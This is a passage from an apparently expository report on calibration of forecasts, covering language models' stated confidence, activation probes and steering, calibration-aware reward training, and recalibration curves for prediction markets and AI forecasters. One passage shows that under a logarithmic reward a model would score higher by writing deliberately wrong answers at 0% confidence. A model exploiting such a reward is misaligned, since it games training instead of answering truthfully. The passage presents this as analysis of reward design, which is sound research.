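With unlimited data and computing power, both approaches would lead to the same decisions. When these are limited, weighting the errors changes which distinctions are worth learning. Suppose a model trained for calibration separates days with a 5% chance of rain from equally common days with a 35% chance. People carry umbrellas only on the second kind and lose an average of 40 cents a day across both. If the weighted model can only separate days with a 17% chance from days with a 23% chance, no day reaches the 25% threshold for carrying an umbrella, so people never carry one and lose an average of 60 cents a day. Adjusting the model's outputs later can't restore the distinction between 5% and 35% days.

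Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training for calibration is at least as good for every such decision. The main condition is that building in preferences makes additional information less valuable to the model during training. Whether this holds depends on the scale of the weights as well as their ratio. Weights of 1 and 1/3 satisfy the condition, but weights of 3 and 1 don't, although both pairs lead to the same reports. Larger weights increase the penalty for errors relative to the resources needed for learning, so the model may learn more. When these conditions hold, the result is a good reason to prefer calibrated training if users' needs differ or may change.

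When people find probabilities hard to use, a less informative model can be more useful if the effort it saves them outweighs the information it loses. Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgments, even though they knew the AI's probabilities were well calibrated. The argument for a less informative model assumes that nothing can be added to the model's output. A developer who can add a simple recommendation, such as "take an umbrella", to a calibrated forecast can save users the effort without losing the information.

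Gans treats RLHF separately because it changes which answers a model writes rather than how it forecasts an event. If the reward measures what users want and those wants are stable, RLHF improves the average answer. If users want different things and the penalty is weak, sampling many answers from the base model and choosing among them for each user can work better, but it takes more computing power every time.

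## Stated confidence: a number the model writes

When someone asks a language model how sure it is, the model writes a number the way it writes any other text, one likely token after another. It might write "90%" in 60% of runs, "95%" in 30% and "80%" in 10%. These shares depend partly on the training text, where people mostly state their confidence in round numbers, so the model is more likely to write "90% sure" than "63% sure". They also depend on post-training, which rewards some answers over others. A reward that depends only on whether the answer is correct does not train the model to state the right level of confidence.

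In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model using a reward of that kind. It answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37. A model with the same accuracy would get these scores by writing "100%" every time, because both scores would then equal its error rate.

### Ways of asking

Most researchers ask for an answer and a probability in the same prompt. Some ask for the probability in a follow-up, before the model answers, or about an answer that they supply. The prompt's wording can also affect the number. One prompt in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) warns the model that it has been "consistently overconfident in past evaluations". A warning like this can lower the number on every question, including those where high confidence is justified.

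SteerConf prompts a model to state its confidence under several framings, from cautious to confident, and combines the results. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested it on mathematics problems with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The ECE fell from 0.35 to 0.24 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.20 for Qwen, but rose from 0.15 to 0.46 for Llama.

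Sometimes the model doesn't write a usable number. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) found that under one wording of the prompt, fewer than 1% of Mistral's replies on two tests contained a confidence that the study's program could read. Most other wordings worked. An analysis that drops unreadable replies can therefore leave out nearly all of a model's answers to one prompt, and the average won't show that they are missing.

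Kim and Kang gave small open models questions with answers already filled in and let them write only the probability. On trivia questions, the models gave a correct answer 11 percentage points more confidence when it was in the dataset's standard form than when it was in another accepted form. Across all the question sets, they gave a correct answer only 6 points more than another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct and wrong answers got the same number in 46% of pairs, and the wrong answer got the higher number in 22%. Answers taken from unrelated questions got an average confidence of 18%, so the models did react to absurd answers, but they mostly failed to separate the right answer from a plausible wrong one.

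### Few numbers, mostly high

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten responses per mathematics question from three open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. Most of the stated confidences were one of a few high values, and fewer than 5% were below 50%. Wrong answers got high values too. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters stated close to the maximum on 97.7% of trivia questions and got 57.2% of them right. (Forecasts of future events tend to crowd around 50% instead, as the next section discusses.)

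Suppose a model writes "95%" on all of 100 questions and gets 70 right. The best correction replaces 95% with 70%, which still doesn't help anyone find the 30 errors. The AUROC is 0.5 because every pair of a right and a wrong answer is tied. If the model had written "90%" on ten of the wrong answers, the AUROC would be 0.67. A 5-point gap can therefore be informative even when both numbers are far too high.

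Crowding also makes the error depend on how hard the questions are. A model that always writes "90%" is 60 points too high where it gets 30% right, and 10 points too low where it gets everything right. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found this pattern in a study with a preregistered plan. Models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones.

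### Stated confidence against token probability

Early studies disagreed about which signal is better. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the model's sampled probabilities. In 2024, Xiong and colleagues found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence, and Ni and colleagues found that token probabilities were better for less common questions.

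Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers run the comparison. In the experiment on prompts described earlier, Kim and Kang also compared the token probability of each answer with its stated confidence, which they kept fixed. The averages over the 20 combinations of model (7 to 9 billion parameters) and question set were:

| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
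| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the prompt that produced the answer | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks answers better than the first of the two token measures and worse than the second. The two token measures have almost the same average expected calibration error because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. The token scores were far lower after the bare question. This brings them closer to a model's accuracy if the model is usually wrong, and further from it if the model is usually right.

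Within a combination, changing the text shifted the ECE gap between stated confidence and token probability by 0.287 on average, nearly as much as the average gap of 0.304. Counting only changes too large to be noise, the better-scoring measure switched in 8 of the 20 combinations by ECE and in 8 by AUROC. The gap also shifted in four larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. When Kim and Kang replaced the bare question with an instruction to give a short guess, much less changed, and the better-scoring measure never clearly switched.

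If a model is scoring its own answers, they recommend measuring token probability under the prompt in use. Measured this way, token probability beat stated confidence on average in both columns of the table, at least for small open models that answer without reasoning first.

Stated confidence is least accurate on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The models got 16% to 29% right, and their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. The ECE was between 0.61 and 0.78 for stated confidence and between 0.09 and 0.50 for token probability. On four easier tests, neither signal was consistently better. This would be expected if stated confidence stays high regardless of difficulty, because high confidence is nearly right when the questions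 are easy.

The token figures also depend on whether the researchers divide by the total probability of the valid answer letters. This choice changed the ECE by an average of 0.149.

Translating a test makes it harder for most models, with a similar effect. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (Grimbly, 2026) tested seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on the same multiple-choice questions in English and 16 African languages. The models were about half as accurate in the African languages as in English. In the African languages, the ECE was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability, while in English the two were essentially equal. The models sometimes chose different answers under the two prompts, but stated confidence still had the higher error on questions where the answers matched. On a second test, which asks whether one sentence follows from another,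 the difference was small.

### Frontier models in 2026

Stated confidence matters more for the leading closed models, because their token probabilities are often unavailable or, after the model has reasoned, very close to 0 or 1. Developers publish few calibration results, so the evidence comes from outside tests.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. The questions included spatial puzzles, calculations, exact words from novels, and facts such as the color of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Guessing at random and stating 25% gives an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75² + 0.75 × 0.25² = 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question, who scored 0.105. Five models did worse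 than random guessing with 25% confidence. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367.

Of the two extremes, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, and its higher numbers went with more correct answers. Nearly all of Flash-Lite's numbers were either around 25% or between 80% and 100%. Crowding is therefore not inevitable. A Brier score, however, rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

The newer GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much calibration can vary with the task:

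- **Spotting AI-made portraits:** Its average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy, according to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026). Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points, and an older model, Llama 4 Maverick, was overconfident by 29.
- **Answering questions as an agent:** In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), it put nearly all its answers in the 90–100% range, with an average of about 98%, and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier of two conditions and mildly overconfident in the other.
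- **Solving open mathematical problems:** Its Ultra version gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and solved 10.3%.

The last result comes from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They asked the model for 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and then had it try. After they removed unclear problems and ones that were already solved, 87 remained:

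| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0 |

Settling nine open conjectures with computer-checked proofs is impressive, but the model's stated chances implied that about 54 would be settled. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by writing "50%" each time. The request may have inflated the stated chances. If the model could not find 100 conjectures with a true chance above 50%, it could fill the list only by overstating the chances of some.

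The order of the numbers was still useful. Their AUROC was 0.714, and the model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, compared with 5 of the other 70. Some of the nine solved problems were closely linked, so this evidence rests on fewer than nine independent successes.

### A better signal inside the model

A model's internal calculations can contain information about its accuracy that its stated confidence lacks. At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can fit a weighted sum of these numbers, called a linear probe, to predict whether the model's answer will be right. Cacioli found that the best probe of Gemma 3 had an AUROC of 0.837 on trivia questions, compared with 0.554 for the model's stated confidence.

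Miao and Ungar fitted one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. They then compared the directions of the probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In Qwen2.5, the similarity was below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model encodes its accuracy and its stated confidence separately, and does not use the accuracy signal in the text it writes.

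Perpendicular weights are weaker evidence than they seem, because two probes can use different activations that rise and fall together and so make similar predictions. The poor calibration of the stated numbers is better evidence that the model does not use the signal.

When Miao and Ungar asked the model for both a confidence rating and a solution in one prompt, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy became opposed, with a cosine similarity as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But they asked for the rating first and recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the effect comes at most from the instruction to solve the problem.

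Steering raised or lowered the stated number by adding a multiple of a vector to the model's activations while it wrote its confidence. For each question, the vector was the average activations when the model stated more than 75% minus the average when it stated less than 25%. On mathematics problems, Mistral's average confidence was 65% without steering and ranged from 23% to 99% with it.

They then combined the two tools. The accuracy probe predicts the model's chance of answering correctly, and a conversion curve gives the amount of steering needed to make the model's stated confidence match that chance. On mathematics problems, this reduced the ECE from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral, from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen.

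The forecast comes from the probe, and the steering only makes the model write it down. Anyone with access to the activations could read it from the probe directly. The experiment does show that a calibrated estimate was available inside these models, although all three had only 7 to 8 billion parameters.

### Rewarding calibrated numbers

Developers can also train a model to state better numbers. Damani and colleagues changed the reward from 1 point for a correct answer to:

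reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence. The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model minimizes its expected Brier penalty by stating q = p. The expected reward is then p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

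Not every proper scoring rule works. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier penalty, the best expected reward is p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p):

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward, Brier | Expected reward, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Under the logarithmic penalty, a model whose best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right would score higher by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence. The Brier penalty avoids this because it never exceeds 1 point.

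On questions like those in training, the model trained with RLCR had an ECE of 0.03 and an accuracy of 62.1%, compared with 0.37 and 63.0% for the model trained only for correct answers. The RLCR prompt also told the model to analyze its uncertainty before stating a number, but this explains little of the improvement, because the same instruction reduced the other model's ECE only to 0.34.

### Teaching the low numbers

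Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers a model writes. Wang and colleagues show that, in a simplified model of training, the push toward a number equals the share of responses that currently use it, multiplied by the amount by which its expected reward exceeds the average. Suppose a model is right half the time on a type of question, and writes "95%" in 99% of its responses and "50%" in 1%. The expected Brier penalty is 0.4525 for "95%" and 0.25 for "50%", and the average across responses is 0.4505. The push toward "50%" is therefore 0.01 × 0.2005, or about 0.002. If the model wrote the two numbers equally often, the push would be about 0.051, roughly 25 times as strong.

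Training Qwen3 with RLCR lowered the ECE but did not improve the AUROC, because the model kept using a few confidence values. The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, adds a round of training on example answers before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the success rate on that question and the response's own grade (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If 30 of the 50 responses are right, the right ones get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%, so the average across all 50 is still 60%.

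Without rebalancing, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%, so the training samples every target value equally often. It also uses reasoning only from correct responses, so that the model learns to write low numbers without learning to copy mistakes.

Cacioli's preregistered experiment trained Gemma 3 without low confidence targets, and the model learned to write a high number regardless of the question. The plan was to sample ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions, turn the number of correct ones into a target between 5% and 95%, and train the model on those targets. To avoid teaching false answers, the plan included only the 1,107 questions on which the most common answer was right. This removed the low targets, and most of the remaining ones were 95%. After training, the AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%, so Cacioli ended the study, as the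 plan required.

A second attempt, which was not preregistered, kept all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. But the successful model wrote almost only "5%" and "95%", about equally often. Answers it marked "5%" were right 22.3% of the time, and those it marked "95%" were right 77.1% of the time. This is probably because the original model had got 85% of the training questions either always right or always wrong, and Cacioli did not balance the targets as CalibSFT does. Accuracy was still 7.5 points below its starting level.

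### How well the gains carry over

All these methods work much better on the kind of question used in training. The table compares the ECE of models trained only for correct answers with that of models trained for calibration as well:

| Model and training questions | Training | ECE, similar questions | ECE, new kinds of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, reading several passages | Correctness only | 0.37 | 0.46 |
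| | RLCR | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Correctness only | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| | RLCR | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Correctness only | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| | RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 |

On new kinds of questions, calibration training cut the error by about half or somewhat more, but even the best result was off by 18 points on average. CalibSFT without reinforcement learning transferred less well. It reduced the ECE from the untrained model's 0.47 to 0.25, but the AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.61, so the stated confidence was lower and also worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

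The AUROC of Cacioli's second model rose from 0.535 to 0.616 on MMLU, which was not in its training. Its accuracy also appeared to rise from 54% to 77%, but that accuracy comparison is uncertain because the training had changed the format of the model's answers.

Confidence estimates that don't come from a model's written answer can also be less well calibrated on new kinds of questions. Damani and colleagues trained a separate model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its ECE was 0.07 on questions like those in training and 0.24 on new kinds.

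## Recalibration curves as a correction for prices and models

Nobody can retrain a market, and most people who use a language model can't retrain it. But an analyst can use a record of past prices or model outputs, and the outcomes that followed, to fit a curve that converts each new number into how often events with similar numbers happened.

### Fitting the curve

In **temperature scaling**, the analyst tries different values of the temperature T in the softmax formula on questions with known answers and keeps the one with the lowest log loss. Changing T doesn't change how the tokens rank by probability. If the raw scores aren't available, the analyst can use the logarithms of the probabilities instead, because they differ from the scores only by a constant, which cancels out.

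**Platt scaling** corrects a quoted number by multiplying its log odds by b and adding a, the slope and intercept of the recalibration line. The analyst picks trial values of a and b, corrects every past number, calculates the log loss, and adjusts a and b until the loss stops falling. With a at 0, the average loss for the ten rain forecasts of 70% and 30% is lowest at the slope found earlier, 1.64, where it is 0.500. It is 0.526 at a slope of 1 and 0.508 at a slope of 2.

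**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher forecast never means a lower frequency. Suppose a forecaster made ten forecasts at each of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and the events happened 10%, 40%, 30%, 60% and 100% of the time. The frequency falls from 40% to 30% between the second and third groups, so the method merges them and gives both 35%. It repeats this until the frequencies no longer fall. The result can follow any rising shape, even a sudden step, but fitting it takes more data than fitting a straight line. With only ten events in the top group here, the method would turn every future 90% into 100%.

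### Where the methods coincide

With two outcomes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with an intercept of 0. Softmax gives odds of exp(z₁ / T) ÷ exp(z₂ / T), so the log odds are (z₁ − z₂) / T, which is 1/T times their value at T = 1. A slope of 1.64 is therefore the same as a temperature of 1/1.64, or about 0.61.

The power method for bookmakers' odds is also temperature scaling, for any number of outcomes. Let rᵢ be the implied probabilities and R their total. Proportional normalization gives rᵢ / R, and applying a temperature of 1/k to that gives:

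(rᵢ / R)ᵏ ÷ sum over all j of (rⱼ / R)ᵏ = rᵢᵏ ÷ sum over all j of rⱼᵏ

The power method chooses k so that the values rᵢᵏ sum to 1, and uses them as the probabilities. In the tennis match, k was 1.134, which is a temperature (1/k) of 0.88. Unlike a temperature fitted to results, k depends only on the prices. If a bookmaker charged no margin, k would be 1 and the power method would change nothing, however much bettors overpaid for outsiders.

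The same map sometimes appears twice under different names. Moshrefi fitted Kalshi's sports prices with Platt scaling and with this curve:

pᵞ ÷ (pᵞ + (1 − p)ᵞ)

The second curve raises the original odds to the power γ, so it is Platt scaling with a = 0 and b = γ. This weakens Moshrefi's view that the two curves' agreement is reassuring because they have different forms. In the last ten minutes of games, γ was between 1.27 and 1.31 in all three leagues, while the Platt slope for hockey was 4.56. This large gap must come from the intercept or the fitting procedure. With no intercept, a slope of 1.3 turns 40 cents into 37%, and a slope of 4.56 turns it into 14%.

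Extremizing is a way of combining several forecasts of one event. The analyst averages their log odds and multiplies the result by a factor d, usually above 1. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, prove that this is Platt scaling of a geometric mean. The average of the log odds of n forecasts is:

(1/n) × sum of ln(pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)) = ln(G / H)

G is the geometric mean of the forecasts p, and H is the geometric mean of the values 1 − p. Rescaling G and H to add up to 1 gives a combined forecast of G / (G + H), whose log odds are ln(G / H). Multiplying these log odds by d is therefore Platt scaling with a slope of d and no intercept. For forecasts of 60%, 70% and 90%, the combined forecast is 76%, and multiplying its log odds by √3 (about 1.73) raises it to 88%. Multiplying the log odds of the ordinary average, 73.3%, by the same factor gives 85%.

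With three or more outcomes, Platt scaling each one separately can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%. Platt scaling each one with a slope of √3 gives 50%, 19% and 8%, which add up to 77%. Temperature scaling all three together gives 62%, 26% and 13%, which add up to 100% before rounding.

### Correcting prices by subject and horizon

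Le proposes correcting a price with the Platt formula, using values of a and b estimated from contracts on the same subject with a similar time to settlement and trade size. The earlier conversion of a 70-cent political contract into 83% used a slope of 1.83 and assumed an intercept of 0. The intercepts in Le's political groups average almost exactly 0, but they are typically 0.21 above or below 0, and the largest differs from 0 by 0.50. Intercepts of 0.21 and −0.21 would change the 83% to 85% and 79%, while intercepts of 0.50 and −0.50 would change it to 89% and 74%. Intercepts for crypto contracts are typically 0.41 above or below 0, so correcting their prices by slope alone is riskier.

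A recalibration curve can lower the Brier score by at most its reliability term, because the curve can't improve resolution. For politics, Le estimates this term at 0.024 out of a Brier score of 0.119, so a perfect curve would lower the score by about a fifth. For sports, crypto, finance and weather, the term rounds to zero, so a single curve for each would gain almost nothing. Separate curves by horizon could still help with weather, where short-term and long-term errors run in opposite directions. The politics estimate gives more weight to heavily traded contracts, so a few big elections may account for much of it.

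Le's millions of political trades concern only about 850 separate events, spread over nine horizons and four trade sizes, so there is little independent evidence for each curve. One remedy is to pull noisy estimates toward the average of all groups. When Le did this, the extra slope attributed to politics fell from 0.156 to 0.107. A correction that uses the raw slopes will therefore tend to overshoot.

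The curves also don't extend to groups that were missing from the data. Le's model predicted the slope fairly well when a single combination of subject, horizon and trade size was left out, but did poorly when a whole subject or trade size was missing. The slopes don't carry over reliably between exchanges either. For political contracts with more than a month left, the slope was 1.73 on Kalshi and 1.08 on Polymarket, so a 70-cent contract would correspond to 81% on Kalshi and 71% on Polymarket.

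Publishing a correction may also make it obsolete. A trader who learns that 70-cent contracts pay out 83% of the time has a reason to buy them until the price rises. On Kalshi, Bürgi and colleagues' measure of the favorite-longshot bias fell by more than half between 2024 and early 2025, though they don't show that traders' learning was the cause. A discount that compensates traders for locking up their money should last longer, because traders who know about it still have to wait to be paid.

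### A test on later markets

Few studies fit a recalibration curve to old markets and test it on new ones. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) does so with data from the play-money site Manifold. It focuses on markets that people open about themselves, such as whether they will go to the gym three times this week. These markets resolved Yes 4.4 percentage points less often than their final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets on outside events.

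They fitted Platt curves to 11,435 markets that opened and settled before 2025, with a separate intercept and slope for the personal markets. On about 2,600 later markets, the Brier scores were:

| Markets and price used | Raw price | Corrected | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal, final price | 0.141 | 0.139 | −0.0058 to +0.0022 |
| Outside events, final price | 0.062 | 0.061 | −0.0020 to +0.0001 |
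| Personal, one day after opening | 0.230 | 0.224 | −0.0122 to +0.0008 |
| Outside events, one day after opening | 0.183 | 0.183 | −0.0032 to +0.0029 |

Every interval includes zero. A single curve for both kinds of market did produce a clear gain of 2.5% on day-old personal markets, but it slightly worsened the score for outside events. Adjusting the curve for how many people had traded and whether the market's creator had traded didn't help.

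The small gains follow from the arithmetic of the Brier score. Subtracting a constant error of 4.4 points from every forecast lowers the score by 0.044² = 0.0019, or 1.4% of 0.141. Most of the score came from prices that failed to separate the people who would reach their goals from those who wouldn't. A recalibration curve can't add the missing information, much of which the people themselves had. Their own orders supplied 38% of the price movement toward the outcome.

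Manifold's traders risk no money, so its errors may not be the same size as Kalshi's. But on Kalshi, too, a visible bias probably isn't enough to produce a usable correction, since Qiu and Qiu also found no significant improvement when they corrected Polymarket's weather prices.

### Remove the margin and the discount first

A curve fitted to raw prices corrects for all the causes of error in its data together, so it becomes inaccurate when the mix of causes changes. Suppose traders push prices toward 50%, a bias that a slope of 1.2 in log-odds would correct, and also want a return of 4% a year on locked-up money. A contract on an event with a 95% chance then trades at 92.1 cents if it settles tomorrow, but at 92.1 / 1.04 = 88.5 cents if it settles in a year.

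An analyst who fits one slope to the year-long contracts needs 1.44 to turn 88.5 cents into 95%. The same slope is wrong for the contract that settles tomorrow:

| Correction | Settles tomorrow, at 92.1 cents | Settles in a year, at 88.5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| One slope of 1.44 | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Remove the discount, then a slope of 1.2 | 95.0% | 95.0% |

The single slope puts the chance of losing tomorrow's bet at 2.8% instead of 5%. It doesn't suit all year-long contracts either, because the slope needed to undo a discount depends on the price. Multiplying the year-long price by 1.04 first gives 92.1 cents in both cases, and the same slope then works for both. (As before, this adjustment doesn't work near 50 cents.)

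Fitting a separate curve for each horizon, as Le does, avoids part of the problem, but the correction fails if the discount later changes. A curve fitted before Kalshi and Polymarket began paying interest on open positions would still correct for the earlier, larger discount.

Bookmakers' margins need the same treatment. In the tennis match, applying a slope of 1.134 directly to the implied probabilities gives 0.828 and 0.241. These add up to 1.069, which is no closer to 1 than before. A negative intercept could bring the total down to 1, but it would be wrong once the bookmaker changed the margin.

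Fees don't need a separate step, because they allow prices to be either too high or too low. They also don't explain why politics needs a different curve. Le calculated an average fee of 1.18 cents per contract in politics, close to the 1.33 cents in sports.

The drawback of removing the discount first is that nobody knows the right rate. Gebele and Matthes's estimates ranged from 3% to 7% a year. A curve fitted afterwards will correct part of an error in the rate, provided that later contracts have similar times to settlement.

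Some types of contract need separate recalibration curves because their prices relate differently to probabilities. In Moshrefi's data from Kalshi, a price of 40 cents corresponds to a probability of about 40% for a single game an hour before the close, about 30% for a parlay, and almost 0% for a hockey game in the last ten minutes. The parlay error is a roughly even downward shift, while the late hockey error is a step that no Platt curve fits. A single curve for all sports prices would be wrong for all three types. Risk premiums cause a similar problem. They shift the prices of good and bad outcomes in opposite directions, so a curve fitted to an even mixture of the two would correct neither.

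### Extremizing the forecasts of a model

Averages of forecasts tend to be too close to 50%, because each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of independent evidence that justifies 70%. Someone with both pieces would say 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is 70%. A slope of 2 corrects the average to 84%. If both had found the same piece of evidence, 70% would be right and a slope of 2 would make it too extreme.

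The AIA Forecaster, a system from the investment firm Bridgewater, averages repeated runs of a language model. In each run, the model (usually OpenAI's o3) searches the news and gives a probability. Alur and colleagues tested corrections to the average of ten runs on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws on prediction markets and public data series:

| Correction | Brier score |
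|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling, fitted to another benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression, fitted to another benchmark | 0.1134 |

When a correction was fitted to the same benchmark, each question was left out of the fit used to correct it. The factor of √3 came from a 2022 paper by Neyman and Roughgarden, so it was not fitted to these questions, and it lowered the score by 5.6%. Isotonic regression lost most of its benefit when the curve was fitted to other questions, because it is flexible enough to fit chance patterns that don't recur elsewhere.

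The best factor in hindsight was 2.27, compared with 1.72 for superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The superforecasters' combined forecasts were therefore also too close to 50%, which suggests that averaging is part of the cause.

Alur and colleagues also think the model itself learned to hedge in post-training. In one example, o3 forecast whether a swimming record would survive the next few weeks. It estimated that such a record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then lowered its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknown risks. Another example is less convincing because the model's forecast was reasonable. It gave a bond index a 60% chance of rising over a month, and such indexes had risen in about 61% of past months. The index did rise, but a factor of √3 would have raised the forecast to 67%, well above that past rate.

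### The same factor on GPT-5.1

A later experiment got the opposite result. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, applied the factor of √3 to forecasts by GPT-5.1, which also searched the news. They used 243 newer ForecastBench questions from markets and 1,344 from data series, and gave the two groups equal weight. The Brier score worsened by 1.68%, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. They did not test whether a difference this small could be due to chance.

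The most likely reason is that they corrected single runs instead of an average. They call the input an average in one passage, but their formula uses the first run. Averaging many runs removes the noise that makes single runs too extreme. Suppose half of all questions have a true chance of 70%, and each run reports 50% or 90% at random. The other half have a true chance of 30%, and each run reports 10% or 50%. Averages over many runs are 70% and 30%, which are perfectly calibrated. But when a single run reports 90%, the answer is yes only 70% of the time, so single runs need a slope of 0.39.

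GPT-5.1's runs were noisy. Averaging ten of them lowered the Brier score by 6.6%, to 0.1417, compared with 3.6% for ten runs of o3. Applying the factor of √3 to GPT-5.1's average would directly test this explanation.

The prompt may also have mattered, but it isn't clear in which direction. It described GPT-5.1 as "a well-calibrated forecaster" and said that the scoring penalized overconfidence. If the description reduced the model's hedging, the factor had less to correct, but if the warning increased hedging, the factor should have helped more. Alur and colleagues had found that changing the prompt did little to reduce hedging in their system.

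GPT-5.1's forecasts could have been somewhat too close to 50% and still have got worse when adjusted by a factor of √3, so the result doesn't show that the model was overconfident. Multiplying the log odds by √3 turns a 70% forecast into 81%, which improves the expected Brier score only if the event happens more than about 76% of the time. That requires a correct slope above about 1.34. A smaller factor might have improved the forecasts.

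The slope of √3 also made forecasts for an event and its opposite less consistent. Yuan and colleagues asked about the two separately, so the forecasts should have added up to 1. The slope raised the squared gap between their total and 1 by 61%, from 0.047 to 0.076. For example, forecasts of 60% and 50% add up to 110%, and the slope increases that total to 117%.

In a third experiment, the benefit of recalibration depended on the model. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tested Platt scaling on a forecasting system that also uses repeated runs. It brought no clear gain with Gemini 3.1 Pro. With Kimi K2.5, preliminary tests showed gains on the Brier Index of 0.7 points when the model could see a market price or other crowd forecast and 1.5 points when it couldn't. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a rise from 70 to 71 means the Brier score fell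 from 0.090 to 0.084. The gain may have been smaller with a crowd forecast because that forecast had already corrected some of the model's errors.

### Timid forecasts and overconfident answers

Factual answers usually need the opposite correction. A model that says it is 95% sure and is right 70% of the time needs a slope well below 1. Comparing it with the timid rain forecasts gives:

| | Quoted | True frequency | Slope needed | Temperature needed | Result of a √3 factor |
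|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timid forecast | 70% | 80% | 1.64 | 0.61 | 81% |
| Overconfident answer | 95% | 70% | 0.29 | 3.5 | 99.4% |

The factor that nearly corrects the forecast lowers the stated chance of a wrong answer from 5% to 0.6%, further from the real chance of 30%.

Post-training can't by itself explain which way a model errs. Alur and colleagues suggest that it makes forecasts too timid, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-trained models were more overconfident than base models on multiple-choice questions. The results may differ because a question about the future leads the model to evidence on both sides, while its reasoning about a factual question often settles on one answer without mentioning the alternatives.

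The direction of miscalibration can differ even among forecasts by one model. Murphy's system tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on those from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics, so Murphy tried a version of Platt scaling with a separate adjustment for each source. A single curve for both sources could have a slope close to 1 and correct neither error.

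## Arbitrage checks and betting applied to models

Fitting a recalibration curve requires a record of past outcomes, but anyone can check whether forecasts are coherent before any of the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.60 and its opposite 0.55, and will bet at those odds. A trader can make a Dutch book by selling the forecaster a contract on each, for 60 and 55 cents. Exactly one of the contracts pays $1, so the forecaster loses 15 cents whatever happens. If the two probabilities added to less than 1, the trader would buy both contracts instead.

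### How traders close the gaps

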